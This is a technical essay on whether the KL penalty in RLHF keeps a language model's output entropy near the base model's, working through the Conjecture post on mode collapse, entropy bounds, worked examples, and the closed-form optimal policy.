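# Does the KL penalty in RLHF keep a model's output entropy close to the base model's, and does ordinary finetuning lack that constraint?

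## The argument and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Human raters compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns by trial and error to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Most implementations also subtract a penalty from that score when the language model drifts from an earlier, frozen version of itself, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

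Language models often lose variety during this kind of training. Ten answers to one question come out nearly alike, though before training the model would have given ten different ones. Researchers call a severe loss of variety mode collapse, and many have blamed RLHF for it. A post on the forum LessWrong on 20 March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, disputed this. The post came out of work at Conjecture, an AI safety company, and argued that the KL penalty keeps the spread of a model's outputs close to what it was before training, while ordinary finetuning on new samples usually has no such penalty.

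The dispute began in November 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher Janus, also then at Conjecture, published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a set of observations on text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's finetuned GPT-3 models. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave almost the same reply every time, often assigning its next word a probability above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it answered 97 far too often, whereas the older GPT-3 model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Janus attributed this to RLHF, including in the post's original title, but published a correction within two weeks because OpenAI had finetuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples instead of using RLHF. The successor, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF, and in Conjecture's tests the bias toward 97 was gone. So the finetuned model looked more collapsed than the RLHF model, and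 the post of March 2023 was an attempt to explain why.

### The stages of training

A base model is a language model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In this argument, "ordinary finetuning" means supervised finetuning (SFT), which continues the same next-token training on a much smaller, chosen set of prompts and responses.

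RLHF usually adds two more stages. Developers first train a reward model on human comparisons of responses, so that it can score any response. They then train the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. A variant called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks whether an answer is right, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem. RLVR doesn't use human preferences, but developers can add the same KL penalty.

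The reference policy is the frozen model from which the KL penalty measures drift. It need not be the base model, and when it isn't, the penalty doesn't directly keep the trained model close to the base model.

### Entropy, and what it can miss

Entropy is the average surprise of a probability distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p log p

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when one output has all the probability and highest when every output is equally likely.

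A hypothetical model writes two-word film reviews, with "very" or "really" as the first word and "good" or "bad" as the second. Before training, each of the four possible reviews has probability 0.25. After training, "very good" and "really good" have probability 0.45 each, and the two bad reviews have 0.05 each. The model's entropy depends on what counts as an output.

| Entropy in nats | Before | After | Loss |
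|---|---|---|---|
| Token level (average over the two positions) | 0.693 | 0.509 | 27% |
| Sequence level (over the four reviews) | 1.386 | 1.018 | 27% |
| Over meanings (good or bad) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 53% |

Token-level entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution, usually averaged over the positions in a text. In the example, the first word is still an even choice after training, with an entropy of 0.693 nats, and only the second word's entropy has fallen, to 0.325. Sequence-level entropy is the entropy of the distribution over whole responses, which here is the sum of those two figures. In the last row, "very good" and "really good" count as one output because they mean the same thing. By that measure, the model has lost about half its variety. The other two measures show a smaller loss because they include the even choice between "very" and "really". If training had removed the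 bad reviews altogether, the entropy over meanings would be zero, but the sequence-level entropy would still be 0.693 nats.

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens and leave far more room for paraphrase. A commenter under the Conjecture post raised this problem, citing a model whose stories all ended in a wedding party. Such a model might look as varied as any other token by token, because a story can reach the wedding in many ways. The commenter suggested measuring semantic diversity instead, or how much sampled responses differ in what they say. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. One of the post's authors replied that they had already tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and had given up because similar completions came out far apart.

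Writers define mode collapse in different ways. The Conjecture post defined it as a large rise in the model's confidence together with a fall in the entropy of its outputs, and tested it mainly on the probabilities of a single next token. Janus meant something broader, "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns", and argued that it involved more than lower entropy. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting that flattens the probabilities, increases a model's entropy. But text-davinci-002 still gave much the same answer about bugs at a temperature of 1.4, and at 1.9 it soon broke down into nonsense without first producing a range of sensible alternatives. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, emphasizes style, with outputs that all start to sound the same. All these usages involve a large loss of output variety, with probability concentrated on a few outputs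 or kinds of output, but a measurement at one level, such as next-token probabilities, can miss a collapse at another, such as style.

### KL divergence and the RLHF objective

KL divergence compares two distributions over the same outputs:

KL(p||q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average log-ratio of p to q, taken over samples from p. It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Swapping p and q generally changes its value, so it is not a true distance, though people often call it one.

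RLHF usually uses the reverse KL, KL(policy||reference), which averages over the policy's samples. For the film reviews, with the model before training as the reference, it is 0.368 nats. This equals the sequence-level entropy the model lost, but only because the reference was uniform. The forward KL, KL(reference||policy), averages over the reference's samples and is 0.511 nats.

The gap between the two directions widens when the policy stops producing some kind of response entirely. If the trained model never writes a bad review again, the forward KL is infinite, because the reference still produces reviews to which the policy gives zero probability. The reverse KL is only 0.693. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the reverse direction heavily penalises a policy for writing what the reference would rarely write. Responses to which the policy gives almost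 no probability contribute little. The standard RLHF penalty for dropping a whole class of responses, which is what people complain about in mode collapse, is therefore finite and sometimes small.

The full objective sets this penalty against the reward. For prompts x and responses y, training looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy||reference)

where r is the reward model's score, E is the average over prompts and over the policy's responses, and β is the penalty coefficient. To estimate the KL term, a training program samples a response from the policy, computes the log-probability of each of its tokens under both models, and adds up the differences.

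Suppose the reward model gives a good review 1 and a bad one 0. The untrained model has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. The trained model has an average reward of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.368β. If β is 2, the trained model's total is 0.164, which is lower than the untrained model's 0.5. If β is 0.1, its total is 0.863, and a model that never wrote bad reviews would score higher still, at 0.931. The penalty therefore discourages drift but sets no fixed limit on it. How much drift it allows depends on β and on how much reward there is to gain.

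### The argument in steps

The post made its case in two sentences and a footnote. Laid out in full, it runs:

1. RLHF penalises KL divergence from the base model.
2. A small KL divergence means a small difference in entropy.
3. Ordinary finetuning has no such penalty.

RLHF should therefore keep a model's entropy near the base model's, and supervised finetuning need not. The argument also assumes, without stating it between the first two premises, that penalising the divergence keeps it small. The film reviews show that this can fail when β is low.

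Developers' published training recipes are the evidence for whether RLHF penalises drift from the *base* model. General accounts disagree about which model the penalty uses as its reference. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of the method's weaknesses, describes the base model as both the starting point of reinforcement learning and the reference for the penalty. Lambert, writing about practice as of 2026, says the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. By his account, the penalty keeps the policy close to a model that finetuning has already changed. If finetuning narrowed that model's output distribution, the penalty helps keep the policy's distribution narrow.

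The size of the penalty matters as much as its anchor. One of the post's authors said in the comments that, according to a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the KL penalty might be "wholly irrelevant". If so, that would weaken the post's argument, which relies on the penalty. A commenter replied that OpenAI had mixed some pretraining data into its RLHF runs, which would act much like a KL penalty even where the explicit one was weak.

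Whether a small KL divergence implies a small entropy difference is partly a mathematical question. The post's footnote sketched a proof that the entropy gap shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does, but added that the constants were "plausibly" too large for this to matter in machine learning. One can calculate whether the bound is tight enough to be informative at the divergences that real training reaches. Training the same model several times with only β changed would test the practical claim more directly. There is some reason to doubt that claim, because *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists strong KL regularisation among the common remedies for collapse and says that collapse persists even under careful tuning. The paper attributes collapse to maximising expected reward over final outputs. However, it makes the remark about existing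 remedies while reviewing earlier work, and it proposes its own remedy, so the claim still has to be checked against experiments.

The premise is right that the usual finetuning loss has no KL penalty to the base model, and the post understates this by calling such penalties "not so ubiquitous" there. But a loss function can constrain entropy without one. Lambert shows that supervised finetuning minimises, up to a constant, the forward KL from the training data to the model, so the loss rises sharply if the model stops producing something common in the data. Janus had made a related point in the correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Next-token training favours calibrated probabilities, which means entropy as high as the data allow, so Janus had found it natural to suspect reinforcement learning when text-davinci-002 produced such low-entropy outputs. Determining what finetuning does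 to entropy requires both the theory of its loss and experiments on the diversity of finetuned models.

The view the post opposed was common at the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of safety strategies published a month earlier, called mode collapse a fairly well-understood difference between models finetuned with reinforcement learning and pretrained ones. In its account, once a model trained with reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns high reward, it gets stuck there and stops exploring others that may be just as good. This compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, while the word "differentially" in the post's title implies a comparison between RLHF and supervised finetuning. Reinforcement learning could well reduce entropy, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* holds, and supervised finetuning could reduce it just as much.

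The post described its authors as "confident but not certain". It noted that they could not test every prompt and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training to support firm conclusions. After OpenAI released its technical report on GPT-4, the post was updated to say that RLHF had made that model's probabilities less well calibrated and its answers lower in entropy. The post also accepted that policies optimized too far against a reward model have low entropy. It still maintained that the link between RLHF and mode collapse was less clear-cut than LessWrong readers generally believed, and that its authors knew of no strong argument why RLHF should cause more collapse than finetuning does. This position is much weaker than the three-step argument and could hold even if one of that argument's premises failed.

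Comparisons of released models give direct evidence about the conclusion rather than the premises, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret because two released models seldom differ only in whether they went through RLHF. The commenter who brought up the wedding parties had used the same GPT-3 models for poetry and ranked their variety in the opposite order, with davinci the most varied, then text-davinci-002, then the RLHF model text-davinci-003.

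## How far a small KL divergence limits a change in entropy

The argument's second step, that a small KL divergence means a small difference in entropy, is a claim about probability distributions of any kind, so algebra is enough to test it. One equation links the two quantities exactly. It uses the surprisal of an output y, −log ref(y), which is large when the reference would rarely produce y. Splitting the logarithm in the definition KL(π||ref) = Σ π log(π/ref), where π is the policy and ref the reference, leaves two sums. Σ π log π is the policy's entropy with its sign reversed. −Σ π log ref, the cross-entropy, is the average surprisal of the policy's outputs. Rearranging gives

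H(π) = cross-entropy(π, ref) − KL(π||ref)

If the policy equals the reference, the KL divergence is zero and the cross-entropy is simply H(ref). Once they differ, the change in entropy has two parts:

H(π) − H(ref) = (change in average surprisal) − KL(π||ref)

The KL penalty measures only the second part. If training moves the policy toward outputs that were already likely, the average surprisal falls too, and entropy drops by more than the KL divergence. If training moves the policy toward unlikely outputs, the average surprisal rises, and entropy can rise too.

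With a uniform reference, as in the film-review example, every output has the same surprisal, so the average surprisal can't change and the entropy lost equals the KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence from a uniform reference therefore amounts to rewarding entropy. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* mentions in a footnote that direct entropy regularisation, as in the algorithm soft actor-critic, often relieves mode collapse in standard reinforcement learning. On Janus's prompt for a random integer between 0 and 100, a uniform reference over the 101 integers would have an entropy of 4.62 nats, and a policy that always answered 97 would incur a KL divergence of 4.62 nats. The premise that a KL penalty preserves entropy is strongest when the reference is uniform, but most next-token distributions are far from uniform.

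### The footnote's proof and the standard bound

According to the post's footnote, a small KL divergence forces the policy and the reference to give nearly the same probability to every output, so their entropies must be close because entropy depends only on those probabilities.

The first step is sound. The standard tool for it is Pinsker's inequality, which limits the total variation distance θ, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (2015) states the inequality for a distance defined as 2θ. With θ running from 0 to 1, it becomes

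θ ≤ √(KL/2)

The second step in the footnote has a gap. It multiplies by the largest gradient of a function on the interval from 0 to 1, on the assumption that this gradient is bounded. But entropy is a sum of terms −p log p, and the gradient of each term, −log p − 1, grows without limit as p approaches 0. This matters for language models because they give most tokens probabilities very close to 0.

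A correct bound exists for any fixed, finite number of outputs M. Sason (2012), in *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling*, gives a short proof of it and credits the result to Zhang:

|H(π) − H(ref)| ≤ θ log(M − 1) + h(θ)

Here h(θ) = −θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) is the binary entropy, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Sason's proof pairs samples from the two distributions so that they agree as often as possible, which is a fraction 1 − θ of the time. If you know one sample in a pair, your remaining uncertainty about the other is at most h(θ) + θ log(M − 1) nats. The first term covers whether the two samples differ. The second covers which of the other M − 1 outputs came up, which adds at most log(M − 1) nats in the fraction θ of cases where they do differ. The difference in entropy between the two distributions can't exceed this remaining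 uncertainty.

*A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy* (Audenaert) derives the same formula for quantum states, which include ordinary probability distributions as a special case, and shows that no tighter bound is possible given only θ and M. Two distributions reach the bound when one puts all its probability on a single output and the other puts 1 − θ on that output and spreads θ evenly over the rest, so the worst case is a collapse onto one output.

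### The bound in numbers

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the two inequalities together give these limits for a single next-token distribution:

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest θ | Largest change in entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.224 | 3.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 1.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.36 |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.12 |

The maximum change in entropy shrinks roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Cutting the divergence by a factor of 1,000 cuts the maximum change by a factor of only 25.

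Whether 3.11 nats is a lot depends on how much entropy a language model starts with. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) compared base Llama-2 and Llama-3 models with aligned ones, which have gone through instruction tuning and RLHF. It reported each model's branching factor, the exponential of the average entropy per token. A branching factor of 12 means as much uncertainty as an even choice among 12 tokens. In the most extreme cases, the branching factor at the start of a response was 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the aligned one, or about 2.5 and 0.18 nats. Overall, alignment reduced the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5, which is a drop of 0.7 to 1.6 nats per token. Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, so the full entropies are somewhat higher.

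At a KL divergence of 0.1 nats per token, the bound allows entropy to fall by more than the 2.5 nats the base model had at the start of its responses. At 0.01 it still allows a fall of 1.07 nats, which is within the range that separated base from aligned models. The bound rules out falls of that size only at around 0.001. Its constants therefore seem too large for it to matter in machine learning, as suspected in the post, except when the divergence is very small.

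Part of the looseness could come from chaining Pinsker's inequality with the entropy bound, since their worst cases need not occur for the same pair of distributions. Reeb and Wolf (2013), in *Tight bound on relative entropy by entropy difference*, avoid this by relating KL divergence directly to the entropy difference and the number of outputs. Even so, entropy can change a lot at a small KL divergence. Suppose the reference gives one token a probability of 0.39 and shares the other 0.61 evenly among the remaining 99,999 tokens, and the policy swaps the two weights. The KL divergence is just under 0.1 nats, but entropy falls from 7.69 nats to 5.16, a loss of 2.5 nats where the chained bound permits 3.1. This reference has far more entropy than any figure Yang and colleagues report, however. The general bounds cover every possible reference, so a tighter bound is often possible for a particular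 one. Ho and Yeung (2010), in *The interplay between entropy and variational distance*, show how to find the distribution with the least entropy within a given total variation distance of a particular reference.

The table covers a single next-token distribution, but token-level entropy averages over many, each with its own preceding words, or prefix. Alhejji and Smith (2019), in *A Tight Uniform Continuity Bound for Equivocation*, proved that the same formula covers such averages. M is the size of the vocabulary, and the formula doesn't depend on the number of prefixes, as long as it is finite. But θ becomes the distance between two joint distributions over prefixes and next tokens. If an experimenter scores both models on the same texts, the average KL divergence per token limits θ just as in the table. If the experimenter scores each model on its own texts, the texts may differ, and θ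 can be large even though the models would nearly agree on any given prefix.

### What it costs to collapse

The bounds depend on M because no formula that contains only the KL divergence can limit the loss of entropy. Suppose a base model gives output A a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 1,000 other outputs. Its entropy is 4.15 nats. A policy that always produces A has zero entropy, and its KL divergence from the base model is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the base model spreads the same 0.5 over a million outputs instead, its entropy is 7.60 nats, and over a trillion it is 14.5. The policy that always produces A loses all of that entropy, but its KL divergence from the base model is still 0.69 nats.

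A stricter limit on the divergence does not change this. If the base model gives A a probability of 0.99, collapsing onto A produces a divergence of just 0.01 nats, while the entropy in the remaining 1% still grows without limit, though slowly, as the number of outputs grows. For that 1% to hold 5 nats, there would have to be about e^494 other outputs, which is more than any vocabulary contains but far fewer than the number of possible 500-token responses. Ho and Yeung (2007) state the general point in *The Interplay between Entropy and Variational Distance*: two distributions can be close in total variation and still have very different entropies if one of them has an unknown number of outputs. Sason adds that with infinitely many outputs, total variation alone implies nothing about the difference in entropy.

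The price of a complete collapse has a simple form. A policy that always gives the same output has a KL divergence from the reference equal to that output's surprisal. The cheapest collapse is onto the reference's most probable output, and its price is the surprisal of that output, a quantity called the min-entropy. The min-entropy is never larger than the ordinary entropy and can be much smaller, as with the 0.69 and 4.15 nats above. A KL budget equal to the reference's min-entropy is therefore enough to pay for total collapse. (Whether the reward makes a collapse worth paying for is a separate question, about the best policy under a given reward.)

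The same rule applies to partial collapses. If a policy produces only one class of outputs and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, its KL divergence from the reference is −log P, where P is the total probability the reference gave to that class. The divergence is 0.69 nats if the policy drops half of the reference's probability, like the policy that never wrote a bad film review, and 2.3 nats if it drops nine tenths.

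The RLHF objective also averages the KL divergence over prompts, so a policy can stay very close to the reference on most prompts and collapse on a few. If one prompt in a hundred asks for a random integer and the policy always answers 97, with a KL divergence of 4.62 nats on that prompt, the average rises by less than 0.05 nats. A low average for a whole training run is therefore weak evidence of what happened on the kind of prompt that Janus and the Conjecture researchers were testing.

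### Tokens and whole responses

The KL divergence per response can be several hundred times the KL divergence per token, and the premise is much more plausible for one than for the other. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token distributions, where the average is over prefixes that the policy writes. Entropy adds up in the same way. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, write out this rule for the entropy of a response and warn that this entropy differs from both the average token entropy they track in training and the entropy over final answers. (They also call KL(policy||reference) "forward", although most writing on RLHF calls it reverse.) The KL term is usually estimated per response, as in the sample code of the RLHF Book's *Lecture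 10*.

The entropy bound is almost useless when applied to whole responses. M is then the number of possible texts, which grows exponentially with their length, so log M grows in proportion to length. For 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, log M is 5,756 nats. With a KL divergence of 1 nat per response, the bound allows entropy to change by about 4,070 nats, or 8.1 nats per token. At 2 nats per response, which is only 0.004 nats per token, Pinsker's inequality allows θ = 1, and the bound no longer rules out any change in entropy.

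The token-level bound is tighter, but token-level entropy can stay high while the responses lose nearly all their variety in some other respect. Suppose a base model picks evenly among 1,000 topics when asked for a story, and after training the policy writes about only one of them. By the rule for partial collapses, the KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over a story of 500 tokens, that is 0.014 nats per token. Most of the divergence comes from the few tokens that determine the topic, and everywhere else the policy's next-token probabilities can match the base model's exactly. If the base model averaged 1 nat of entropy per token and its stories were equally varied within every topic, the entropy of a story would fall from 500 nats to 493, so average token-level entropy would drop by only 1.4%.

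The model whose stories all ended in a wedding party may have been a case of this. A less extreme policy has a smaller KL divergence from the base model. For example, raising one topic's share of the stories from one in 1,000 to one in two, and scaling the other topics down by the same factor, produces a KL divergence of 2.8 nats per story, or under 0.006 per token.

A small KL divergence can also go with a large fall in token-level entropy when the reference model already has a low-entropy way of writing that it rarely uses. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that alignment works largely this way, by steering a model toward stock openings such as "Sure", after which even the base model's continuations are predictable. In support, they found that the branching factor dropped quickly when they gave base models short openings in the style of an aligned model. Suppose a base model begins its response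 with such an opening once in 1,000 times. A policy that always begins that way, and otherwise writes exactly as the base model would, has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats per response. If the opening halves the branching factor for the next 500 tokens, the response loses about 350 nats of entropy, some 50 times the divergence.

The identity explains the discrepancy. Nearly all of the entropy loss appears as a fall in average surprisal under the base model, because the policy now writes text that the base model finds highly predictable, and the KL penalty doesn't count that fall. After the opening, the two models would behave almost identically on the same prefixes, but their own outputs would have very different entropies. Results in the Conjecture post hint that such low-entropy modes are common. Most of the other prompts tested there soon led to loops of three or four repeated sentences, most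 often with the base model. A loop has almost no entropy once it has started. A policy that always looped would be useless, but its KL penalty would be small if the base model often loops anyway.

### Increases in entropy

A small KL divergence doesn't prevent entropy from rising, either. Suppose a reference gives one answer a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 1,000 others, for an entropy of 0.125 nats. If the policy lowers the first probability to 0.9 and spreads 0.1 evenly over the rest, its entropy is 1.016 nats, about eight times as high, while its KL divergence from the reference is 0.144 nats. The entropy gain of 0.891 nats equals the rise in average surprisal under the reference, from 0.125 to 1.160 nats, minus the KL divergence.

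The Conjecture post reported cases in which RLHF models had higher-entropy outputs than base models. This is compatible with a KL penalty but not explained by it, because the penalty discourages divergence from the reference model whether entropy rises or falls. It would therefore discourage a policy from correcting an overconfident reference.

Entropy can rise only so far, and the limit depends on the reference. *ARES* (2025), which presents a method for matching a model's reasoning effort to the difficulty of the problem, treats the KL term as a "thinking budget". It shows that a cap on KL divergence also caps the expected value of the policy's reasoning length, or of an entropy-based measure. The cap depends on the reference's moment-generating function for that quantity, an average that gives exponentially more weight to high values. If the reference occasionally produces very long or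 very uncertain reasoning, the policy can do so much more often with only a modest KL divergence, but if the reference almost never does, a policy near it can't do so often. The same argument applies to decreases and leads to a version of the premise that doesn't depend on M.

### When the premise holds

The number of outputs drops out if the reference's surprisal varies little from one output to the next. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* proves that the gain in average reward grows at most with the square root of the KL divergence, provided that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference, which means that extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve of some width σ. Putting surprisal in place of reward, and adding the KL term from the identity, gives

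|H(π) − H(ref)| ≤ σ√(2·KL) + KL

When the reference is uniform, σ is zero, and the entropy lost is again at most the KL divergence. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) discusses a related bound with a weaker requirement, which is that the second distribution has finite varentropy (the variance of its surprisal).

This bound can be much tighter than the one based on M. Suppose the surprisal of a 500-token response has a σ of 22 nats, roughly as it would if each token's surprisal fluctuated independently by 1 nat. A KL divergence of 1 nat per response then permits an entropy change of about 32 nats, or 0.065 per token, compared with 8.1 per token from the bound for whole responses. Real models may have a σ close to this in ordinary cases. Yang and colleagues found that for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average surprisal per token varied less between samples as responses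 grew longer.

But a standard deviation mostly reflects typical responses, while the condition depends on rare ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a surprisal 400 nats below the average, because it loops or opens with a stock phrase. By producing only such responses, a policy can lower its average surprisal by 400 nats with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. The inequality can hold in that case only if σ exceeds 100. So the guarantee holds for a reference without rare low-entropy modes, but the experiments with stock openings suggest that base models have them.

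Other conditions restrict how much training changes the distribution, rather than restricting the reference. Sason's bound tightens when no single output accounts for much of the difference between the two distributions. With 100,000 tokens and θ at 0.224, the permitted change in entropy falls from 3.1 nats to 2.1 if no token's probability moves by more than 0.0022, and to 1.8 if, in addition, no token's probability more than doubles or falls by more than half. But these conditions rule out collapse onto one token by assumption, and a KL penalty does not enforce them. A limit on the mean can also replace the limit on the number of outputs. *From Classical to Quantum* (2021) numbers the outputs from zero upward and obtains a tight bound for infinitely many of them by limiting the mean of those numbers.

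When there are few possible outputs, the original bound is often good enough. For the 101 integers in Janus's prompt, a KL divergence of 0.1 nats limits the change in entropy to at most 1.56 nats for any reference distribution. If the reference has 4 nats of entropy, the finetuned model must keep at least 2.44 nats, so its output could not collapse. This requires the divergence to be that small on this prompt, not just on average over the training set.

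The same reasoning limits how far topic entropy can fall, provided that the KL divergence per *response* is small. Grouping responses by topic can't increase the divergence, so the divergence over topics is at most the divergence over whole responses. If the reference picks evenly among 1,000 topics, a policy within 1 nat of it per response keeps at least 5.9 of the 6.9 nats of topic entropy. For a 500-token story, the 1-nat limit works out to an average of at most 0.002 nats per token.

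## What the best policy under a KL penalty looks like

The bounds above apply to every policy within a given KL divergence of the reference. RLHF is meant to find the policy that maximises E[r] − β · KL(π||ref), which has an exact formula. From this formula, we can calculate the entropy that any training algorithm would produce if it fully succeeded.

### Deriving the formula

The equation that links entropy and KL divergence splits the penalty into two parts:

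−β · KL(π||ref) = β · H(π) − β · cross-entropy(π, ref)

The entropy term favors spreading probability over many outputs, while the cross-entropy term favors outputs that are likely under the reference. These can conflict, because always producing the reference's most probable output minimizes the cross-entropy but gives zero entropy. Without any reward, the two terms balance exactly when the policy equals the reference.

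To find where they balance once there is a reward, move the reward inside the logarithm:

E[r] − β · KL(π||ref) = β · Σ π log(ref · e^(r/β) / π)

The products ref · e^(r/β) don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution:

π* = ref · e^(r/β) / Z

The objective then equals β log Z − β · KL(π||π*). Z doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π = π*. π* multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

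Only the ratio of reward to β matters here. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect as dividing β by 10, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

### How entropy changes as the penalty weakens

Let λ = 1/β. At λ = 0 the penalty is infinitely strong and π* equals the reference, and as λ grows the penalty weakens. The entropy of π* is log Z − λE[r] − E[log ref]. The derivative of log Z with respect to λ is E[r], and the average of any other quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. Therefore

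dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log ref) − λ Var(r)

with the covariance and variance taken under π* at the current λ.

The variance term can only lower entropy, and it equals the rate at which the KL divergence from the reference grows. The covariance term is the change in average surprisal, so it lowers entropy if the reward favours already likely outputs and raises it if the reward favours unlikely ones.

Suppose the reference gives three outputs probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.

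| β | Probabilities under π* | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.51, 0.30, 0.19 | 1.02 | 0.0007 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.61, 0.30, 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.92, 0.08, 0.00002 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | almost 1, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00000003 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

With β at 0.01, the best policy puts almost all its probability on the highest-reward output, even though the second output's reward is nearly as high. The policy's KL divergence from the base model is then about 0.69 nats, the surprisal of the highest-reward output under the base model. At this β, that divergence reduces the objective by only 0.007 units of reward.

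Even when the penalty is strong, entropy can fall much faster than the KL divergence rises. At β = 10 the policy has lost 0.013 nats of entropy, about 19 times its KL divergence. This is because the covariance term initially changes entropy in proportion to λ, while the KL divergence grows with λ². For small λ the entropy lost is roughly ρσ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of surprisal under the reference and ρ is the correlation between the reward and log ref. Without the factor ρ, this is the leading term of the bound σ√(2·KL) + KL from the previous section. The best policy can therefore lose entropy nearly as fast as the bound allows when the reward closely tracks the reference's probabilities.

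If we reverse the rewards, so that the most likely output scores 0 and the least likely scores 1, entropy first rises as β decreases, reaching 1.09 nats at β = 1, then falls to 0.45 at β = 0.1 and almost to zero at β = 0.01. Such a rise could explain some of the cases in the Conjecture post where an RLHF model had higher entropy than the base model.

The formula also shows when the KL penalty keeps entropy close to the base model's. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so the KL divergence per response is at most 1/(8β²). At β = 1 that is 0.125 nats, and no output's probability changes by more than a factor of 2.7. If the surprisal of a 500-token response has a standard deviation of 22 nats throughout, as in the earlier example, the entropy of the response changes by at most about 11 nats, or 0.022 per token. At β = 0.1 the bound on the KL divergence rises to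 12.5 nats, and an output's probability can change by a factor of 22,000.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, gave the formula an influential interpretation. They start from reinforcement learning with no penalty, where the best policy puts all its probability on the sequence with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse and stress that better training can't prevent it. Even with perfect exploration and a reward that captures human preferences exactly, the best policy has zero entropy, unless several sequences tie for the highest reward, in which case any mixture of them is equally good. They cite reports of degenerate, repetitive text from reward maximisation in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

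Adding the KL penalty changes the target to π*, whose formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, e^(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior, an updated version of the reference model. Korbak and colleagues conclude that this is why RLHF can keep the reference model's fluency and diversity.

The claim holds in a narrow sense, because the penalty rules out a complete collapse. For any β above zero, π* gives some probability to every output that has some probability under the reference. But this doesn't guarantee that entropy is preserved. In the table, the second output's probability at β = 0.01 is about one in 800 million, so a million samples would almost certainly not include it.

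Bayes' rule doesn't preserve the entropy of a prior either. Strong evidence leaves a Bayesian confident, and dividing the reward by a β of 0.1 has the same effect as counting the same piece of evidence ten times. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues explain in *Interactions with other approaches*, a part of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, that a strong penalty gives a modest update and no penalty gives an infinite one. They suggest using bounded rewards to limit the update. Whether the policy stays diverse therefore depends on β, but Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

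### Small differences in reward

Z is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[ref(a)/ref(b)] + (r(a) − r(b))/β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) bases its argument on this equation, in which the ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one is more than 10⁴³ times as likely. No reward model is accurate enough for a gap of 0.1 to justify that ratio. The collapsed policy is the optimum of the objective, so a better optimiser would reach it more reliably.

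When two outputs have equal rewards, the reward term vanishes, and the best policy keeps the reference's ratio between their probabilities at any β. If the reference produces one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the best policy, and weakening the penalty doesn't help the rarer one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because by their standard all good outputs should have high probability. But the Conjecture post was about whether RLHF keeps the variety the model already had, and by that standard an unchanged ratio is a success. GX-Chen and colleagues' result therefore supports the post's argument where rewards are exactly equal, but undermines it where they differ.

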